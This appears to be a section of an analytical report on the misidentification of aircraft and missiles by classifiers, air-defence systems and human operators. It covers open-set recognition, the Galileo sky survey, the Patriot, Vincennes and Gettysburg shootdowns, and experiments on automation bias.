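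A classifier can score how unfamiliar an object is by measuring its distance from the training data. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) does this for drones that software identifies by their radio signals. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a signal's features lie from the centre of each known class, allowing for how widely the class spreads in each direction. The software rejects the signal if its distance from the nearest class exceeds the average for that class by more than three standard deviations. If members of a class lie 2 units from the centre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 3.5.

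In the invented meteor example, measuring distance from the training data would show that the meteor was unfamiliar. If the missiles in training averaged 5 kilometres per second with a standard deviation of 1, the meteor would be 25 standard deviations from that average. But with a neural network, the distance is between features that the network learned in order to separate the known classes. If a new object differs from a known class only in a property that didn't help separate those classes, its features may fall in the middle of that class.

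Rainey and colleagues tested whether distance can show when a classifier is likely to be wrong. They set a limit that should flag 1 per cent of images like the noisy ones used in training. It correctly flagged all 7,200 photographs of everyday objects and all 7,200 images of pure noise. But the four networks they examined closely also flagged between 48 and 92 per cent of the clean simulated images, which they classified accurately. They flagged only 16 to 32 per cent of the matching real images, which they classified less accurately. On real images from a much steeper angle, the network that flagged the most was also the most accurate. Discarding every flagged image would therefore have removed many correct answers, and an unflagged image could still have the wrong label.

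Open-set recognition trains a classifier to name known objects and reject all others. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that this is difficult because the unknown objects could come from an enormous range. Flynn and colleagues trained their networks to recognise ten vehicle types and reject three "confusers", then added unseen types to the test. Training pushed the features towards large values for the ten types and towards zero for the confusers, and the system rejected any object whose features were too small overall.

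They also tried an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data. The table compares one network with the average of 25.

| Training images | Networks | Accuracy on the ten known types | AUROC | Accuracy when confusers count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 1 | 43% | 0.823 | 41% |
| Simulated only | 25 | 35% | 0.797 | 32% |
| Simulated and 250 real | 1 | 86% | 0.912 | 71% |
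| Simulated and 250 real | 25 | 92% | 0.952 | 74% |

Averaging cancels mistakes that differ between networks, but not those that all 25 networks learn from the same poor data. With simulated images alone, averaging made every figure worse. The paper's text says that the ensemble improved AUROC for every amount of real data, but its table shows a drop from 0.823 to 0.797 in that case.

The last column is the most relevant to a warning system, because in real use nobody knows in advance which objects will be familiar. Even the ensemble with real training data fell from 92 to 74 per cent when it also had to reject unfamiliar objects. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the loss to confusers that the system labelled as one of two known types.

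None of these methods helps if the system fails to detect the object. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), which studies object detection in ordinary images, warns that neither AUROC nor FPR95 shows when a detector has ignored an unknown object.

### An anomaly detector watching the sky

The Galileo Project, a research programme based at Harvard, looks for objects in the sky that don't match anything known. *Commissioning an All-Sky Infrared Camera Array for Detection of Airborne Objects* reports results from eight infrared cameras in Massachusetts from January to May 2024. A neural network detected objects in each frame, and other software joined the detections into tracks. The developers trained the network entirely on synthetic images, which worked better than a mixture of synthetic and real ones.

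The system recorded 502,015 tracks. Software flagged a track as unusual if its length was more than three times the straight-line distance between its ends. The researchers described this fixed rule as deliberately simple, and it did not use a learned classifier. The software flagged 81,873 tracks, or 16 per cent. Most were clouds, which drift so slowly that small errors in position make their paths look tangled. People checked the flagged tracks by eye and could not identify 144, or 0.03 per cent of all tracks.

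The researchers think these 144 were probably ordinary objects too, since a single set of cameras cannot measure distance and most of the objects appeared very small. They also calculated an upper limit of 18,271 unusual tracks, which comes mainly from their allowance for human error. They assumed that the share left unidentified after review could be wrong by 10 percentage points, or about 8,200 of the 81,873 flagged tracks.

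Misses are harder to count. During the same months, 8,550 aircraft with transponders passed through a camera's view while it was recording, and the network detected 3,678 of them (43 per cent) in at least one frame. The rule for unusual tracks would also have missed a missile or drone flying straight, because it flagged only winding paths.

The project has since added sites that can measure distance. *An Assessment of the Triangulation Capabilities of a Multi-Site All-Sky Infrared Camera* (Loeb, Delacroix and colleagues, 2026) reports 213.6 million detections and 5.3 million tracks from one week in May 2026 at three sites near Las Vegas. When all three sites contributed to a position, the calculated distance was within 5 per cent of the distance derived from transponder data for 99 per cent of aircraft. Software can use the distance to calculate an object's true speed and size, which should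 resolve many cases that remain ambiguous with one site.

Small objects remain difficult. The array identified half of the aircraft whose wingspan covered 1.8 pixels. A balloon 80 centimetres wide, like the hobby balloon that an American fighter may have shot down over the Yukon in 2023, would cover that many pixels only within about 300 metres. The number of tracks is also a problem, because a test for unfamiliarity that flagged just 1 per cent of ordinary tracks would give people about 53,000 of them to review each week.

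### Does learning reduce false alarms or move them?

Learned classifiers are most useful where harmless objects are common and differ from threats in subtle ways, as birds do from small drones. *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024) explains that birds and small drones can have similar radar cross-sections, speeds and paths, which may cause many false alarms. However, a drone's spinning propellers add a rapid pattern to the Doppler shift that a bird's flapping wings do not. A learned classifier can pick out such patterns, called micro-Doppler signatures, without an engineer describing each one. Researchers also use these signatures to identify ballistic targets, according to *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026).

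A classifier cannot learn to tell objects apart by a difference that its sensor has not measured. The classifier in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) did poorly at separating bombers from airliners because the two moved alike and had similar radar cross-sections. Adding other data, such as a transponder signal or a flight plan, might separate them, but a bigger network with the same inputs probably would not.

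The evidence that classifiers make more errors on unfamiliar inputs comes mainly from the vehicle experiments. The accuracy of Shaya's network dropped from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent when only the scenes changed, and a developer who tested it only in familiar surroundings would not have seen the drop. An adversary can also manipulate inputs, for instance with the kind of jamming that Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) study in *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*.

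Both claims can be true of the same system. Suppose an older, rule-based classifier raises a false alarm for one in 1,000 harmless objects, whether familiar or new. A learned replacement cuts the rate to one in 10,000 for familiar objects but raises it to one in ten for new ones. If one object in 1,000 is new, the figures for a million harmless objects are as follows.

| Classifier | False alarms from familiar objects | False alarms from new objects | Total |
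|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 999 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Learned | 100 | 100 | 200 |

With these invented figures, the learned system gives 80 per cent fewer false alarms overall, but 100 times as many from objects that nobody has seen before. Crews have the least experience to help them dismiss those alarms, so a large fall in total false alarms would not be enough to decide whether to trust machine learning in nuclear warning.

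To compare false-alarm rates, researchers would have to run machine-learning and rule-based classifiers on the same real tracks and count false alarms separately for familiar and new objects. The vehicle experiments included no such comparison, and the Galileo Project did not run a rule-based detector alongside its neural network. Even for radar images, where researchers have decades of data, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports that nobody has systematically verified how well detection models perform in bad weather or on partly hidden targets.

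## What has happened when weapons were fired at misidentified objects?

Classifiers that follow fixed rules have also mistaken harmless objects for weapons, and some of those mistakes have killed people. In 2003, an American air defence system's software classified a British jet as an incoming missile, and the system's operators fired at it. Investigators can judge how far the software was to blame in such a case only if they know how much of the decision the operators had left to it.

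### How much the machine decides

Air defence systems work at roughly three levels of automation, and many can switch between them.

| Level | What the system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Tracks objects and displays data about them | Identifies the object, decides and fires |
| Fires with consent | Classifies the object and prepares to engage it | Must authorise the shot |
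| Fires unless stopped | Classifies the object and engages it | Can halt the engagement |

The second and third levels correspond to the semi-automatic and automatic modes of Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes both modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. In either mode, the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

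Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard would have fired only in a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and identification is harder. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. But crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, because people cannot control every step of a ballistic missile engagement quickly enough. The Army kept relying on automatic mode afterwards, despite anecdotal reports that Patriot had nearly engaged friendly aircraft during the war.

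Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice, even in a mode that gives the crew control, because nobody can supervise it properly.

### The Tornado, March 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, Universal Time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the aircraft began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The battery's crew believed the missile was coming straight at them and fired in self-defence. Their interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres) and killed both men on board.

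The radar was tracking a real aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British board of inquiry's list of eight contributory factors, which includes Patriot's classification criteria but not a faulty radar measurement. Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The board thought that much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was thought to have, would have been appropriate.

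The criteria also included failure to answer identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. The Tornado did not reply. Its encrypted IFF had passed a check before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could not follow it without knowing about the fault.

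Coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes needed to check for it. The board counted this as another contributory factor. But loading the codes might not have saved the Tornado if the power failure had disabled its whole transponder.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had little information about other aircraft in the area. Their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed.

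US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but criticised the rules for not protecting friendly aircraft.

This case's place on the scale is not entirely clear. The board says the crew decided to engage and launched the missile, which would be firing with consent, but Hawley's account implies that batteries were using automatic mode at the time. The difference may have mattered little to a crew that had one minute to decide and had been trained to believe the label.

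### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a battery fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but with their launchers on standby. The software could still select a target, but nothing would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

In early April, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare for a possible engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in that mode.

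The interceptor had its own seeker for the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's simpler conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's account, they were responding to a false track, and the aircraft happened to be in the wrong place. The agreement of the three posts adds little evidence if the same interference or data misled them all.

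An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, finding that there had been enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor. Hawley considers this hindsight and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. This is the clearest example here of a system that fires unless someone stops it. An officer did give the order that released the launchers, but he or she did not mean to open fire.

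### Few enemies among many friends

Patriot otherwise did well in the 2003 war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, and Patriot batteries destroyed one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the whole war, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Two of the 11, or 18 per cent, ended with the loss of a friendly aircraft. Two errors could make up so large a share of the engagements because enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft.

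The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. It also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. This weakness undermined the classification rules, because the lack of a reply is strong evidence of a missile only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply.

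The Army had also been warned about misclassification. In his 2007 report, Hawley describes a series of operational tests in which Patriot's software misclassified objects. Later upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 about the dangers of automated air defence, so he has some interest in showing that the accidents were predictable. But the Defense Science Board independently reached a similar conclusion. It found that the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for skies with many friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

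After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, the order that protected friendly aircraft might have led to deaths on the ground.

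The Defense Science Board describes a third misidentification, in which the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy missile system.

### What USS Vincennes recorded and what its crew believed

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All roughly 290 people on board died. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles.

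In this case, Aegis belongs at the lowest level of the scale. It tracked the aircraft and displayed data, but people identified the target, and the captain, William Rogers, turned the firing key. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out afterwards that Aegis was never meant to identify an aircraft's type.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony, which differed on nearly every important point.

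| | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A civilian code from take-off to impact | A military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent of 1,000 feet per mile |
| Speed | 383 knots at impact, close to an Airbus's usual climbing speed | Increasing speed, as if to attack |
| Route | 3.35 miles from the centre of an airway 20 miles wide | Off its route and moving into position to attack |

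The military code was probably real but came from a different aircraft. An IFF operator had set his equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and had to adjust the setting by hand to follow the airliner as it flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried radio signals unusually far. The equipment may therefore have picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground, which the operator attributed to the airliner. The code did not appear again. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but no one else challenged the identification.

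The report of a descent is harder to explain, because the operator who kept repeating it had a display that should have shown the altitude rising. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reject information that does not fit that expectation.

In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. But Aegis had matched the airliner to a track from another ship, USS Sides, and now listed it as 4131. The computer had given 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards an aircraft carrier in the Gulf of Oman. The report Rogers received was therefore accurate, but it described the jet, which was descending at 450 knots, instead of the airliner.

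This would explain how a crew with accurate data could report a descent. However, the 1988 investigators say the airliner received the number 4131 within seconds of its detection. If so, it is unclear why Rogers would still have been using 4474 several minutes later. The explanations are compatible, because a crew who expected an attack would have had less reason to question a report about the wrong aircraft.

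Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive, because the aircraft was still unidentified, was approaching the ship and had not answered its warnings. Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The decision to fire came about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner, and Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide.

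Aegis contributed to the error indirectly. Its altitude data were accurate, but the large screens Captain Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time. He could not easily find the data himself, so he depended on what his officers told him. Crowe recommended a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, according to Cox, even though his ship did not have Aegis. He had heard that it was an F-14, but it did not react when he aimed his missile radar at it, as a fighter probably would have. It also gave off no radar signals typical of an F-14 and was climbing gradually. Carlson assumed that Vincennes had better information than he did and did not pass on his view.

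The rules for American ships also made the error more likely. They required crews to label every aircraft from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", although civilian traffic in the region was heavy. Omani air traffic controllers handled more than 1,700 commercial flights in one week that July. Crist later ordered a change to the rule.

The airliner's failure to answer warnings was also weak evidence of an attack. Cox counts seven on the military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on the frequencies that air traffic controllers used. The pilot was busy with a short flight and may not have heard the warnings, or may not have realised they were meant for him.

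The investigation found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crowe said that Iran bore the main responsibility because it had started the gunfight and let an airliner fly into it. Cox adds facts that the Navy initially withheld, including that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters while chasing the boats. Some other American captains in the area believed that Rogers had created the danger himself.

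### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years later, another Aegis cruiser fired on friendly aircraft. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier had launched strikes on the Houthis in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had replied with drones and anti-ship missiles. When the F/A-18s returned to the carrier, the cruiser's crew mistook them for more missiles.

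Gettysburg fired at two jets. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit and survived. The second missile missed its target by about 100 feet (30 metres), according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

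The two jets appeared on the ship's displays as "unknown" instead of friendly, and the crew concluded they were missiles. The published findings do not blame the software for classifying the jets as missiles. The captain decided to shoot, so this was at most a case of firing with consent.

Several systems that should have identified the jets as friendly had failed or were working badly:

- The ship's IFF had intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed old data or failed to match replies to radar tracks, and the crew on watch did not know that it was not working.
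- Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. It failed for about three hours that evening.
- The ship had reduced the coverage of its main radar so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.
- A radar aircraft overhead, which could have provided a separate view, also had problems with its radar.

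The crew were poorly prepared to notice what was missing. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days earlier. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned 10-day exercise with the group to two days. The cruiser's officers had not helped plan that night's strikes, and some of the crew did not understand when the jets would return. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew were also changing watch.

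Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so a quicker order might not have saved the first jet, but it would have reduced the danger to the others.

Accounts differ on how much the equipment was to blame. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions poor joint training, a lack of cohesion and the crew's failure to challenge one another forcefully, but not the faulty IFF. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also describes an IFF malfunction. The investigators' conclusions, as quoted by TWZ, include the faulty IFF and data link among the circumstances of the incident. A Navy officer also told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships and needed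 a software fix. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, which suggests that the equipment had not worked properly.

The investigators nevertheless found that the captain's decision was wrong, given all the information available to him. They said that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

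This standard was stricter than the one investigators applied to Rogers, whom they judged largely on what his crew had told him. The captain of Gettysburg had to answer for what he could have found out. Under that standard, Rogers might have had to explain why nobody checked the altitude on a nearby display.

### Four recent incidents

Less has been confirmed about four more recent incidents. In February 2026, a laser weapon near El Paso, Texas, fired at what officials told reporters was a party balloon. Accounts differ on whether the laser hit it. In spring 2026, Lithuanian forces nearly fired on an ultralight aircraft. Both objects were small and slow, like some of the objects American fighters shot down in February 2023.

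Danish troops may have opened fire as an airliner passed in September 2025, according to a revised report the Danish army issued in October 2026. Because it is unclear whether they fired, it is hard to say what they thought they had detected.

The largest loss of the four was in March 2026, when a Kuwaiti pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. If that report is right, the case belongs near the bottom of the scale, because a pilot chose the targets and fired. Three losses would also suggest that the mistake continued after the first shot, as it did on Gettysburg.

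### What automation contributed

The four well-documented cases involve several separate errors, and automation played a different part in each.

| Automation's part | Errors |
|---|---|
| Caused the error | Patriot's software labelled the Tornado as a missile. A Patriot launcher fired when an officer wanted it only to be ready. Aegis may have given an old track number to a different aircraft. |
| Passed on an error from elsewhere | Patriot turned radar interference into a missile track and treated a broken transponder as a sign of an enemy. Gettysburg's displays showed friendly jets as unknown because identification data were missing. |
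| Had no part in the error | A Patriot battery had not loaded the IFF codes. An operator on Vincennes matched a stray code to the wrong aircraft. Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. |

The categories overlap. People wrote the broad rules that caused the Tornado's false label, and a better display might have corrected the false belief on Vincennes. The second category is the easiest to overlook, because the software may be working exactly as its designers intended. Patriot, for example, was following its rules when it counted the Tornado's failure to answer identification signals as a sign of a missile.

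None of these four cases was a fully autonomous engagement, in which a system chooses a target and fires with no person able to stop it. The F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 came closest, but an officer released the launchers and someone could have aborted the interceptor. Requiring clear consent for each shot would probably have prevented that launch. It would have made little difference on the two cruisers, where the captains had already given consent.

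## Does a human check catch the error?

Armed forces rely heavily on the person who must approve a response to refuse a mistaken one, but the captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg each approved one. To do this, the person needs enough time to examine the evidence, the skill to judge it, information that does not come from the system under review, and the authority to refuse.

A person is more likely to catch a sensor's error if they have time, independent information and the ability to refuse to act on the warning. Petrov had most of these in 1983. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could also have refused, but they had little time and little independent information.

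An approval step can catch only false alarms. If software classifies a real missile as harmless, nobody receives a request to approve anything.

### How often do people follow a wrong adviser?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more images in which parts of the aircraft were hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each.

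In most rounds, an adviser then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the description.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When there are only two possible answers, advice that is randomly right half the time will contradict the first answer in about half of all cases. Participants may therefore have changed their answers in as many as 46 per cent of the cases where the advice contradicted them.

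People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers on an AI's advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, their chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice image wrong also changed their answers more often in response to the advice, more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

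These figures show the adviser's influence but not the harm it did, because a change could also correct a mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated the two. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the image.

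| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of trials with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain why they followed wrong advice less often than the public, though they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public did little better than guessing during practice, so they had little reason to resist advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

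The bottom row of the table is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But only about half the advice was correct, so the 44 per cent of all trials counted as rejections is nearly 90 per cent of the trials with correct advice. Correct advice could have contradicted the cadets that often only if nine in ten of their first answers had been wrong, so the count must include many cadets who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

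A harder task produced a much larger effect. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, although they did not know its responses were random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to launch a simulated missile.

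When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but after a disagreement only 53.8 per cent were right. These figures imply that participants gave up about 53 per cent of their correct answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, so they kept some ability to tell good answers from bad. But when the robot was wrong, their final answer would have been right only about 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent if they had ignored the robot.

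Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model real military target identification. They also never told participants which answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was worthless, whereas crews who watch for missiles learn afterwards which alarms were false.

Wrong automated suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

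That result does not fit the pattern in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found a strong bias used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. Low motivation probably explains part of the bias in those studies, but it is a less likely explanation for the radiologists, who were doing their own job and still lost much of their accuracy.

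### Do soldiers trust machines too little?

Some recent military experiments found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real system that recommends targets. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike might cause high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), apparently describing the same experiments, adds that more detailed information closed the gap between the groups entirely. It reports no automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

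According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, the paper compared recommendations from an AI with those from human analysts. If so, the result shows that soldiers were warier of the AI than of a colleague. That wariness would be a safeguard only if they refused the AI's mistaken recommendations more often than its correct ones.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked people to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The labels had no significant effect in either direction in simple scenes, where people were confident in what they could see for themselves.

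Participants' confidence may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 per cent on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it. People seem to defer most when they cannot judge for themselves. A missile-warning operator sees a track or a bright point, never the object itself, and so resembles Holbrook's participants more than the Australian ones.

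### What do rare alarms do to an operator?

Long quiet shifts make people less attentive. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in the later half-hours.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that volunteers searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did.

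People can fall into the same inattention when a machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a classifier can therefore weaken the human check, because the operator sees fewer mistakes and has less reason to look for them.

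If most alarms are false, the likely problem is that operators will distrust them. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms had proved true. In the illustrative missile detector described earlier, 1.8 per cent of alarms are real, so an operator who responded this way would ignore about 98 per cent of real attacks.

Real operators do not always behave this way. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined almost 500 collision alerts at five American air traffic control centres. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but they found no evidence that controllers at the centres with more false alerts ignored more of the true ones or reacted more slowly. The controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar and often acted before the alert sounded. Having this independent information seems to have kept them from trusting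 every alert or dismissing them all.

Fatigue can make an operator's confidence misleading, so a commander who asks a tired operator "How sure are you?" may get a less useful answer than usual. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing in undersea threat detection*, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. The software that flagged possible threats did not improve detection when participants were alert.

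Missile-warning crews regularly see test launches and so get practice recognising them. No crew has seen a nuclear attack, however, so they can practise for one only with simulations. Their record of rejecting false alarms is evidence of skill, but a crew that automatically dismissed every alarm would have an equally good record so far.

### The missile over Poland, November 2026

On the night of 19 to 20 November 2026, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, Polish forces tracked 11 objects that might threaten Poland, three of which crossed the border. Two Swedish Gripen fighters were helping to guard Polish airspace under a NATO command centre in Germany. According to UA.News' *A Swedish Gripen was authorized to shoot down a Russian missile*, the centre had issued a "condition-based order", which let pilots decide for themselves to destroy a target once it met certain conditions.

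A Swedish pilot tried to intercept an object that commanders believed was a Kh-101, a Russian cruise missile. Because of severe weather, the pilot could not identify it by eye or with the aircraft's electro-optical sensors, and did not fire. General Ireneusz Nowak, the operational commander of Poland's armed forces, gave this account to a Polish newspaper, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Swedish Gripen pilot unable to shoot down suspected Russian missile over Poland*.

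All three objects fell on Polish territory without injuring anyone. Officials first described them as two missiles and a jet-powered drone. UA.News reports a revised count of one missile and two drones, but Lidovky.cz reported the following week that all three were Kh-101s. If the pilot's target was one of the three, it was a real missile. Investigators took days to identify the objects from wreckage, so it is not surprising that a pilot could not identify one in thick weather.

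The pilot had time, skill and authority, but no independent information because of the weather. When a check cannot be completed, the outcome depends on the default set by the rules. The Gripen pilot's default was to hold fire, while a Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless someone intervenes.

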